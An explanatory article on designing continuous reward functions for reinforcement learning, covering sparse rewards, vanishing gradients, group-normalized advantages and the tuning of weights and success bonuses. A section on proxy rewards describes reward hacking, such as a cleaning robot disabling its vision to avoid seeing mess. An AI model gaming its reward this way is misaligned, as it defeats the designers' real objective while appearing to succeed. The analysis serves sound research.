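# Reward Hacking and Vanishing Gradients in Hand-Designed Continuous Reward Functions

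## How reward functions train agents and why designers make them continuous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. A designer writes the scoring rule rather than the correct behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to raise its score. Engineers have trained walking robots, game players and language models this way. A hand-designed continuous reward is a formula written by a person whose value changes gradually with some measured quantity, such as the distance between a robot's hand and its target. Designers use such formulas because a program often learns nothing from the more obvious rule, which gives a point for success and nothing otherwise.

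The *agent* is the program being trained. At each step it observes a *state* (for a robot arm, roughly the positions and speeds of its parts and the location of the target) and takes an *action*, such as moving its gripper two centimetres to the left. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each possible action a probability, and training changes those probabilities. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from start to finish. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one complete response.

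The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6 times as much as the same reward now. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

### How the score changes the policy

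A large family of methods works by following a gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its neural network) raises the expected return fastest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give several equivalent forms of it, of which the most useful here is

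g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here, θ is the set of parameters, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. E is an average over episodes. The weight A is the *advantage*, which is the expected return after taking this action minus the expected return from the same state when the policy acts as usual.

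The update makes actions more likely if they led to above-average scores and less likely if they led to below-average ones. Only a score's difference from the average affects the update, so if every attempt scores 500, the policy doesn't change. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the advantage from a batch of attempts, for instance by subtracting the batch's average score from each score.

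### Why rewarding success alone can stall

Take a robot gripper that starts 1 m from a target point and succeeds if it comes within 5 cm. The example has a real counterpart in the Farama Foundation's *Reach*, a standard simulated task in which a seven-jointed arm has 50 steps to bring its gripper within the same 5 cm. (The real task is gentler. The target lies at most 15 cm from the starting point along each axis, so never more than about 26 cm away.)

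The natural reward, 1 inside the 5 cm zone and 0 outside it, matches the designer's goal exactly. Suppose an untrained gripper's attempts end at points spread evenly through the ball of radius 1 m around the target. The success zone fills 0.05³ of that ball, or one part in 8,000, so a batch of 50 attempts contains a success about once in 160 batches. In every other batch, all the scores equal the average of 0, so every advantage is 0. The policy therefore doesn't change, and the next batch is no more likely to contain a success.

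*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models, describes one such run. The reward came from an exact pass/fail check on a task the model could not do at all, so the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps and the model learned nothing from them.

When an agent never earns a reward, mixing in easier tasks can get training started without a continuous reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The untrained model never found one. They ran a standard method and three others that researchers had built for hard problems of this type, and all four finished with a success rate of zero. Training worked when they mixed in easier graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could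 sometimes solve. Adding graphs with only two branches, or with very short ones, didn't help.

The flat region can also trap an agent that has already learned something. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained bidding agents in a simulated auction where bids below 5 lose and earn nothing, while bids above 5 win but cost more as they rise. The best bids are therefore just above the edge of the flat region. The agents started with bids of around 10. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method (one that trains a second network to estimate returns) improved substantially, then crossed the edge and stayed near zero for the rest of training. Subtracting an estimated average from the scores made another method steadier near the edge, but it could not provide a direction back once winning bids had almost disappeared from the batches.

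### Three rewards for one gripper

A continuous reward fills the flat region with differences. Write d for the distance in metres between gripper and target. Three candidate rewards for the gripper are:

- success only: 1 if d ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0
- minus the distance: −d
- a bell curve: exp(−d²/2σ²)

The *Reach* task comes with the first two, except that its success-only version pays −1 outside the zone and 0 inside. Over an episode of fixed length that differs from 1-and-0 only by a constant, which the advantage subtracts away. The bell curve stays between 0 and 1, which makes it convenient to add to other terms, and its width σ is for the designer to choose. With σ = 0.5 m the three rewards take these values:

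| Distance from target | Success only | −d | Bell curve, σ = 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0 | −1.00 | 0.135 |
| 0.90 m | 0 | −0.90 | 0.198 |
| 0.50 m | 0 | −0.50 | 0.607 |
| 0.06 m | 0 | −0.06 | 0.993 |
| 0.04 m | 1 | −0.04 | 0.997 |

Suppose four attempts end with d = 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 m. All four fail, so the success-only reward gives them the same score. Under −d, the average score is −0.95 and the advantages are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15, so the update favours whatever the gripper did in the two closer attempts. The next batch should end a little nearer, and the process can repeat until some attempts succeed.

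Between the bottom two rows of the table, the distance falls from 6 cm to 4 cm, which turns failure into success. The success-only reward rises by a full point, while −d rises by only 0.02 and the bell curve by about 0.004. Both continuous rewards give plenty of guidance far from the target but barely change at the boundary between failure and success.

Designers often combine the two kinds for this reason. MathWorks' *Define Observation and Reward Signals in Custom Environments*, a page of software documentation, states that continuous rewards generally improve convergence and discrete ones can slow it, and recommends a mixture for many cases. In its example, a sliding vehicle with two thrusters receives a bonus of 10 close to its target, a large penalty for straying far away, and a smooth penalty everywhere that grows with its displacement, tilt and use of thrust. Adding reward to the task's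 own reward to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. One form, potential-based shaping, has been proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

### How much the extra detail helps

Experiments comparing pass/fail and graded rewards mostly favour the graded ones. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to mark points on images. The pass/fail reward gave credit only to marks within a fixed distance of the correct point, while the graded reward decreased linearly with distance, so near misses still received some credit. The model used the marking tool 0.23 times per sample under the pass/fail reward and 0.643 times under the graded one. These figures show how often the model used the tool but don't directly measure how accurate its marks were.

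A pass/fail cut-off also costs something at the other end, once the agent succeeds regularly. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw boxes around objects in photographs and scored each box by its overlap with the correct one. When the reward only recorded whether the overlap exceeded 0.5 or 0.75, the models did as well as any on the loosest test, at about 0.78, and fell behind on tests stricter than their own cut-off. Past the cut-off, a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one earned the same. More attempts per image didn't make up the difference. (The pass/fail models also trained under a different algorithm from the graded one, which muddies the comparison somewhat.)

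Partial credit may not need to be finely graded. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained a language-model agent on retail tasks that take many turns. The agent's held-out score was about 0.52 before training. Training on a pass/fail reward lowered it to 0.484, while training on partial credit raised it to 0.563. A reward with just three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of partial credit's advantage over pass/fail. There were only five runs per reward, and they varied a good deal, but the three-level result is evidence against the idea that smoothness itself produces the improvement.

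*SSL* (2026) goes further and argues that a few tiers are better than a continuous scale. If one mouse click lands 42 pixels off and another 47, the difference is probably luck, but a continuous reward will still reinforce whatever else differed between the two attempts. In the paper's measurements, continuous rewards made the gradient estimates 2.1 to 3.5 times more variable than four-tier rewards did. Low variance alone isn't enough, since a batch of identical zero rewards has no variance but gives the agent nothing to learn from. Together with the retail result, the argument suggests that an agent needs a reward that meaningfully separates its *current* attempts. Three levels can do that when the attempts already spread across all three. If a gripper's attempts all end between 0.8 and 1.1 m away, three coarse levels would probably give them all the same reward, while −d would still separate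 them.

### Dense is not the same as continuous

Density and continuity are different properties of a reward, though writers often treat them as one. A *dense* reward comes at all or most steps of an episode, while a *sparse* reward comes only at rare events, typically success. A *continuous* reward varies by degrees, however often it comes. For example, a reward of −d given to the gripper once, at the end of the episode, is continuous but not dense. The same is true of the box-overlap score. *Coverage, Not Targeting* calls its partial credit "dense", but the property that matters in its comparison with pass/fail is that the credit is graded.

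The difference affects what the agent learns. If the gripper receives −d once at the end, only its final position matters. Suppose instead that it receives −d at each of 50 steps, without discounting. Staying 1 m from the target then returns −50, moving to the target at 2 cm per step returns −24.5, and moving there at 4 cm per step and then holding still returns −12. The per-step version therefore rewards speed, even if the designer didn't care about it.

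Dense rewards can also be zero at every step. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried assign credit to each step of the model's reasoning based on how much it changed the chance of eventual success. When no attempt ever succeeded, every step received zero credit. When the researchers used a stronger model to estimate those chances, about half of the steps or more received non-zero credit, but the training still failed.

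### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, measured separately from the training reward. A *proxy reward* is the reward used in its place during training. For the gripper, the true objective is to end within 5 cm of the target, and −d is a proxy. The true objective is often much harder to define. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), proxies are simpler specifications of an objective that nobody can observe directly, and designers correct these proxies by training an agent, watching it and editing the formula by hand.

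*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an influential early account of it. In one example, a cleaning robot earns reward when it detects no mess, so it might switch off its own vision.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

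J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

that is, if moving from one policy to the other looks like progress by one measure and like decline by the other. The gripper supplies a pair at once. Let one policy always stop at 6 cm, and let another reach the target exactly in half its attempts and stay at 1 m in the rest. By final distance, the policy that always fails scores −0.06 and the policy that succeeds half the time scores −0.50. The bell curve with σ = 0.5 m ranks them the same way, at 0.993 against 0.568.

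Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, so hackability shows only that optimizing the proxy could go wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads a real agent to exploit it.

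Two complaints about hand-designed continuous rewards recur in the literature. The first is that they lose their gradient. Far from the target, a narrow bell curve is nearly as flat as the success-only reward, and if the agent's attempts all score about the same, the update is close to zero. This is the *vanishing gradient* of reward design, and it would leave the agent stuck on much the same problem that the continuous reward was meant to solve.

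The second complaint is that agents exploit these rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimize but poorly aligned with what the designer meant, and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from. According to Yang and colleagues, each term that a designer adds to help the agent is one more thing for the policy to exploit, and a success-only reward is harder to exploit because it has fewer terms.

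## How the learning signal disappears

The phrase "vanishing gradient" has three meanings, two of which concern reward design. In deep learning it usually refers to a signal that shrinks inside the network, regardless of the reward. Backpropagation works out how each parameter affects the output by multiplying derivatives from successive layers. If ten layers each contribute a factor of 0.25, less than a millionth of the original signal remains.

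A *flat reward* is one whose formula gives nearly the same score when the gripper moves a little. It often causes a *near-zero update*, a training step that barely changes the policy because the attempts in the batch scored nearly alike. But flat regions don't affect the update if the agent never visits them, and a steep reward still produces no update if every attempt ends at the same spot.

### From a flat curve to a small update

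Most reinforcement learning algorithms never calculate the slope of the reward. They only compare scores. The slope matters because, for attempts that end close together,

difference in reward ≈ slope × difference in distance

so the spread of the scores is roughly the slope times the spread of the distances. If the slope is tiny, the advantages are tiny too.

For the bell curve exp(−d²/2σ²), the size of the slope at distance d is

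(d/σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

This slope is zero at the target, rises to a maximum of about 0.61/σ at d = σ, and falls towards zero beyond that. With σ = 0.1 m, the slope is about 6 per metre at d = 0.1 m but only about 0.0002 per metre at d = 0.5 m. If the gripper's attempts end around half a metre away, with a spread of 5 cm, their rewards differ by roughly 0.00001.

The problem is far worse at the starting distance. The four attempts from the previous section, which ended 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 m from the target, would all earn less than 0.00000000000002 under this narrow bell. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding any other reward term of normal size would erase the differences between them.

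Widening the bell to σ = 0.5 m restores the learning signal far from the target. The slope at half a metre rises to about 1.2, and the same four attempts get advantages of roughly −0.09, −0.04, +0.02 and +0.10. But at d = 1 cm the slope falls from about 1 to 0.04. The rewards for ending 1 cm and 3 cm from the target now differ by 0.0016, compared with 0.039 under the narrow bell, so there is little signal for precise positioning once the gripper is near the target.

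Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't help, because it scales every slope equally. With the narrow bell-shaped reward, the slope at 0.1 m is more than 30,000 times the slope at 0.5 m, whatever the constant.

### Choosing the width

For a fixed distance d, the slope is steepest when σ = d/√2, or about 0.7d. The best width therefore shrinks as the agent improves and d decreases.

In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training rule. They trained a humanoid robot to copy kung fu and dance movements, with tracking rewards of the form exp(−x/σ), where x is usually a squared error. The reward stays near 1 whatever the robot does if σ is much larger than the typical error, and near 0 if σ is much too small. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derived that the best σ equals the final policy's average error. Nobody knows that error in advance, so their method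 keeps a running average of the current error and lowers σ whenever the average drops below it. In one example, a low-stance punch, the σ for the head and hands fell from 0.00099 after 5,000 steps to 0.00032 after 150,000, and the hand followed its intended path more closely as σ fell.

They only let σ shrink, to keep training stable. But if the policy gets worse late in training, the bell-shaped reward could be too narrow to give a useful learning signal at its new, larger errors.

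### Lines, parabolas, cut-offs and long tails

The bell curve is one shape among several. The table gives the slope, in reward per metre, of six rewards for the gripper.

| Reward | 1 m away | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: −d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic: −d² | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Clipped linear: max(0, 1 − d/0.3) | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Bell, σ = 0.1 m | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0002 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
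| Bell, σ = 0.5 m | 0.54 | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Long-tailed: 1/(1 + (d/0.1)²) | 0.02 | 0.15 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The last four rewards all stay between 0 and 1, so each can rise by at most 1 in total on the way to the target. A steeper slope in one place therefore means a shallower slope somewhere else. The long-tailed curve spreads its rise over a greater distance than the bell, and at half a metre its slope is still hundreds of times that of the narrow bell.

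The linear reward is never flat, which makes it a strong default for a task this simple. Xie and colleagues still prefer the exponential to a plain negative error because it has a lower bound, which helps stabilize training, and because it makes several terms easier to weigh against one another. A quadratic penalty has no such bound, so a single attempt that ends 5 m away scores −25 and dominates its batch. The quadratic is also flat at the target, so, like the wide bell, it makes precision hard to learn.

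Some designers combine shapes. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid controller whose tracking terms have the form 5·exp(−e/10) − e², where e is a rescaled tracking error. The exponential has a slope of about 0.5 even when the error is almost zero, and the quadratic gets steeper as the error grows, so the combined term is not flat for small or large errors.

Clipping has the opposite effect, since it deliberately creates flat regions. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) used it to make exploration harder in a simulated walking task. The original reward varied smoothly between 0 and 1 with the walker's height and speed, and the modified version replaced every value below a threshold with zero. Exploration became progressively harder as the threshold rose, and with a high enough threshold, a continuous reward is close to a success-only reward.

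### The tolerance function

The DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control tasks, offers most of these shapes through one function, called *tolerance* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018, *DeepMind Control Suite*). The designer chooses an interval of acceptable values. The reward is 1 inside the interval and, by default, 0 outside it. If the designer also sets a *margin*, the reward falls smoothly outside the interval and reaches a chosen value when the distance from the interval's edge equals the margin.

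The available bell-shaped and long-tailed curves never quite reach zero, while linear and similar curves can reach zero at the margin and stay there. *dm_control* (2020), a later paper on the software, points out that because every term lies between 0 and 1, averaging or multiplying terms keeps the result in that range.

The margin plays the same role as the width σ. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, an adaptation for robot simulation, uses a bell curve by default and sets its value at the margin to 0.1. The reward falls to 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, at twice the margin and to a billionth at three times the margin. A long-tailed curve through the same point still gives 0.027 and 0.012 at those distances. So a designer who sets a 20 cm margin for a gripper that starts a metre away has in effect written a success-only reward, even though the code looks continuous.

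(The same file also shows how easily these formulas go wrong. Its "hyperbolic" option gives 0.5 just outside the acceptable interval, where a smooth curve would give nearly 1. The reward therefore jumps at the edge.)

The tasks in the suite use rewards of several shapes. The reward for a simulated swimmer falls off with a long tail, so the swimmer gets some guidance even far from its target. The reward for the running cheetah is its forward speed divided by 10 m/s, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Every backward speed earns 0, the same as standing still, so a cheetah sliding backwards gains nothing by slowing down a little. The random movements of an untrained policy may well include some forward motion, in which case the flat half does little harm. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) used a related shape on a real four-legged robot. The reward was constant within a band of target speeds and fell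 linearly to 0 outside it. The robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes.

### Tracking terms for legged robots

Rewards for legged robots often consist of bell curves, one for each quantity the robot should match. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the main term is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between the commanded and actual horizontal velocity in metres per second. Its slope is greatest at an error of about 0.35 m/s. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s earns 0.018, and the slope there is about 0.15, roughly a twelfth of the maximum. This is a weak signal, but the robots still learned. At an error of 2 m/s, the slope would be about 0.000002.

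Papers scale the squared error by σ differently, so copying a width such as "σ = 0.3" from one project to another could produce a very different reward. The formula here divides by 2σ². *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) divides by σ² and uses σ = 0.30 m for body positions, so the slope peaks at an error of about 21 cm. *APEX* (2025) divides by σ itself and uses σ = 0.01 for foot positions, so the slope peaks at about 7 cm.

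Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, calculated how fast these terms fade. The slope falls to 30% of its maximum at about 2.2 times the error where it peaks, and to 3.5% at about 3.2 times that error. The slope matters more directly here than in most work because the training method differentiates the reward itself, using a learned model of the robot's physics. A robot far from the motion it should copy therefore gets almost no gradient from its largest errors.

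The remedy was to have the policy output a small correction to the joint positions in the reference motion, so that even an untrained policy roughly follows it. Without this feature, the policy could still learn from the tracking rewards, but it needed an average of 1,751 training iterations to reach a set score instead of 1,422, with three runs each. This result fits the explanation about flat rewards but doesn't prove it, since a policy that starts from the reference motion also has less to learn.

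Another way to keep an agent out of the flat region is to end the episode when it gets there. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller for the shape of the plasma in a fusion reactor. The reward falls from 1 for a perfect match to 0.1 at an average distance of 8 cm, and would be below 0.006 at 16 cm. Training episodes end once the plasma is more than 16 cm off.

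### A limit on the size of the update

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, made the link between similar scores and small updates exact. Write V for the expected reward on one prompt, and s for the standard deviation of the reward across the responses the model might give to it. They proved that

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · J · s^(2/3)

Here ‖∇V‖ is the size of the gradient, L is the length of the response in tokens, and J measures how much a change in the network's parameters can change its raw scores for the next token. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper bound on the gradient's size falls by a factor of 100.

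The reason is visible in the policy gradient from the previous section, which for a single prompt is

∇V = E[(r − V) · ∇log p]

where r is the reward of a response and p is its probability. Language models turn raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and under softmax the vector ∇log p can never be longer than √2 · L · J. The other factor, r − V, has an average size of at most s. The gradient therefore can't exceed √2 · L · J · s. (This short argument gives a ceiling proportional to s itself, which is tighter than the published one. The theorem's conclusion is the same.)

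The theorem assumes softmax outputs and rewards within a fixed range. It bounds the exact gradient for one prompt, averaged over all possible responses, and does not directly apply to a batch of prompts. The bound is only an upper bound, so a small spread in rewards guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the spread is large.

The expected reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the gradient vanishes whether a model's responses all score 0.1 or all score 0.9, although only the model scoring 0.1 has much left to learn.

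Robots usually choose actions from a continuous range, so the theorem doesn't cover them as stated, but a similar argument applies. The gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the return multiplied by the typical length of ∇log π, and that length depends on the policy and its exploration noise but not on the reward.

### Does this happen in practice?

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. The rewards were task-specific scores or learned reward models. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread. One of these datasets consisted of questions about passages. Before reinforcement learning, the model often just continued the passage, so nearly all its responses received similarly low rewards. Reinforcement learning had less effect on such prompts. Across the question-answering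 prompts, the initial spread had a correlation of 0.48 with the change in reward, compared with 0.05 when the same model learned from example answers.

Reinforcement learning can fail even when the model doesn't have to find a good answer by chance. To rule out poor exploration as the cause, the researchers built small classification tasks where they could compute the exact gradient over every possible answer. A correct label earned 1 and any other earned −1, and for some inputs the model had learned to give the correct label a very low probability. On those inputs, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while learning from examples reached one quickly. These rewards were pass/fail, so the problem isn't limited to continuous ones.

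On the question-answering data, the default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101, and the obvious fixes didn't improve on it. Three higher learning rates gave 0.053 or less, and more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs didn't help either. Training briefly on example answers before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537. Using only 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the examples in this first phase still gave 96% of the final reward that the full phase produced. Like Chen's correction to the reference motion, this approach leaves the reward function unchanged and moves the policy to where the reward varies.

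A higher learning rate fails to restore the signal from prompts whose rewards barely vary, partly because it enlarges every prompt's contribution to the batch equally, so theirs remain negligible beside the others. Adam, a standard training method, has the same limitation because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. This applies only when other prompts in the batch have more varied rewards. If a gripper has a single task and a uniformly weak reward, rescaling can restore the size of its whole update, but whether that update points in a useful direction depends on the noise.

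### A perfect ranking can still teach slowly

In a follow-up paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how the spread of a reward affects training speed. A *reward model* is a network, usually trained on human preferences, that scores responses. Researchers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two responses correctly.

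The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3). The variance here is s² averaged over prompts under the starting policy. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. The paper also shows that, for a simplified kind of policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong.

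In the gripper example, the narrow bell, the wide bell and −d all rank any two final positions in the same order, so all three are perfectly accurate by this measure. But from a metre away, only the wide bell and −d are useful for learning.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, all rescaled to a common range. They treated one high-quality reward model as the true objective. They then made a compressed copy of it that kept every ranking but brought the scores closer together, which reduced the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Training on the compressed copy raised the true objective much more slowly than training on less accurate models with higher variance. Across the rewards tested, variance under the starting policy correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the gain in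 the true objective. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, so their direction is more reliable than their exact values.

Some imperfect proxies beat training on the true objective for the first couple of epochs. With longer training, though, the true objective levelled off sooner under a proxy, and it could start to fall as the model exploited the proxy's errors. A steep reward helps the policy start learning, but whether the policy keeps improving on the true objective depends on the reward's accuracy.

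The best reward also depends on the policy. When the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, none of the four was best for every language model. Likewise, the gripper's narrow bell helps only a policy that already gets within 10 cm.

### Dividing by the group's spread

If small differences between scores cause small updates, one remedy is to enlarge the differences. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, does this automatically. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

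(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

usually with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all the rewards are equal, every numerator is 0 and the group contributes nothing. If they differ at all, the division stretches them to a standard size.

For example, if four responses have rewards of 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.500, the mean is 0.500 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 would give the same advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of eight, a response that scores slightly above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it had succeeded and the others had failed.

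Normalization can restore the learning signal when a reward is too flat. Suppose four gripper attempts end at 45, 50, 50 and 55 cm under the narrow bell. Their rewards are all below 0.00005, but after normalization the closest attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others are negative. This is a real improvement in a simulator that measures distance exactly. But at 80 cm and beyond, the rewards are so much smaller than even a constant of 0.00000001 in the denominator that the advantages return to almost zero.

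This becomes a problem when the scores are noisy. If the four responses above were equally good and the differences of 0.001 came from a slightly erratic grader, the update would still push the policy towards one of them at full strength. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the rewards are estimated from a limited sample of people's responses. When the differences within a group are no larger than the error in those estimates, the sign of an advantage depends on which people were sampled.

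*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error in the normalized gradient. With a fixed amount of noise, this minimum error is inversely proportional to both the reward variance and the number of attempts. A prompt with a hundredth of the variance would therefore need a hundred times as many attempts to have the same minimum error.

Experiments support the worry for continuous rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), however, reports that the division lowers gradient variance and makes training more stable. Both can be right, because the division helps when small score differences reflect real differences in quality.

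Pass/fail rewards are safer here because, in any group with both passes and failures, the group size sets a minimum for their standard deviation. A group of eight reaches that minimum, about 0.33, when it contains one success. Dividing by 0.33 enlarges reward differences about threefold, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates. For groups of 64 to 128, the factor is at most about 10. The standard deviation of a continuous reward has no such minimum, so the enlargement can be a thousandfold or more.

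One alternative is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats this choice as the main difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Without the division, small differences in reward stay small, which can help or hurt, and a group with identical rewards still contributes nothing. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a group whose rewards barely differ gets smaller advantages than groups whose rewards differ a lot.

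Adding artificial differences in reward is less promising. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial responses with a reward of 0 to a group in which every response is correct. This gives the correct responses a positive advantage that grows as more zeros are added, but the paper found that a larger advantage didn't improve performance. That makes sense because the added zeros don't distinguish the best correct response from the others.

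### When each kind of reward fails

A pass/fail reward loses its signal when the attempts in a group all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is uniform with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With pass/fail rewards, the chance that all eight attempts in a group get the same reward is 92% when the success rate is 1%, 43% at 10%, under 1% at 50%, and 66% at 95%. When rewards are only compared within a group, identical rewards give no learning signal, so pass/fail rewards waste the most attempts at the beginning and end of learning.

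A continuous reward loses its signal when all attempts land on a flat part of the curve, such as the far tail of a narrow bell, the top of a wide one, or anywhere beyond a clipping point. The success rate doesn't matter directly. A gripper can learn from −d even if it always fails, and it can keep getting more precise even if it always succeeds. But no distance-based reward can help if every attempt ends at the same distance, for instance because the same obstacle blocks them all.

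Noise is a second cause of failure, mostly with continuous rewards. Once an algorithm rescales the advantages, the spread of the scores matters less than its size relative to the measurement error. Designers can check both before a long run by scoring a batch of attempts from the untrained policy, and scoring some of them twice if the grader is inconsistent. Verma's *What Broke & Why* lists the spread within each group among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

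## Why weights and scales need repeated tuning

A reward with a usable slope can still lead to the wrong behaviour if its terms are out of proportion. Most hand-designed rewards are weighted sums. The designer has to choose the width and scale of each term, the weights between terms, the size of any success bonus, and whether an ordinary step earns a positive or a negative reward. Each choice changes what the others should be, so designers rarely get them all right the first time.

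*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a typical case, a small two-legged robot that learns to walk through a maze. Its reward at each step adds up five terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Progress along the route | 50 × the progress made in that step |
| Reaching the goal | +100, once |
| Moving forward faster than 5 cm/s | +0.02 |
| Hitting a wall | −0.5 |
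| Turning | −0.005 × the turning speed |

Some of these numbers correct the effects of others. The robot could avoid every wall penalty by standing still, so the designers added a small bonus for moving. They set the progress weight at 50 so that even a small advance, worth about 0.5, would stand out from the penalties. If they later doubled the wall penalty because the robot hit too many walls, the bonus for moving might become too small to keep it from standing still.

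Collision penalties are often hard to tune. *Trajectory First* (2025) notes that a robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too low and avoids all contact if it is too high. When the researchers sharply raised the penalty in a button-pressing task, an existing training method produced policies that never touched the button.

Automated reward design has the same sensitivity. In *Eureka*, a language model writes reward code, trains policies with it and revises it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that in one round on a button-pressing task, Eureka wrote eight working reward functions, and the resulting policies had success rates from 0% to 89%. Later rounds in systems like this mainly adjust coefficients.

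### How large must the success bonus be?

Suppose the gripper earns the bell-shaped reward exp(−d²/2σ²) at every step, with σ = 0.1 m. When it enters the 5 cm zone, it receives a bonus B and the episode ends. A gripper that hovers just outside the zone earns exp(−0.125), or about 0.88, per step. If it hovers forever, its return is

0.88 + 0.88γ + 0.88γ² + … = 0.88 / (1 − γ)

Hovering outside the zone gives a discounted return of about 88 at γ = 0.99 and 8.8 at γ = 0.9. Entering gives a bonus B but ends the per-step rewards, so the best policy enters only if B is larger than the return from hovering. A bonus of 50 is therefore large enough at γ = 0.9 but too small at γ = 0.99, even though the per-step reward never exceeds 1. At γ = 0.99, a better training algorithm would only make the gripper hover more reliably.

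If the bell has weight w, the general condition is

B > w · exp(−0.05²/2σ²) / (1 − γ)

The weight, the width, the bonus and the discount factor all appear in one inequality, so changing any of them can undo a choice that worked before. With w = 1, the smallest sufficient bonus is:

| Width of the bell | Reward per step for hovering | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.03 m | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 | 249 |
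| σ = 0.1 m | 0.88 | 8.8 | 88 | 882 |
| σ = 0.5 m | 0.995 | 10 | 100 | 995 |

If a designer widens the bell-shaped reward from 0.03 to 0.5 m so that the gripper gets a signal far from the target, the designer also needs a bonus four times as large.

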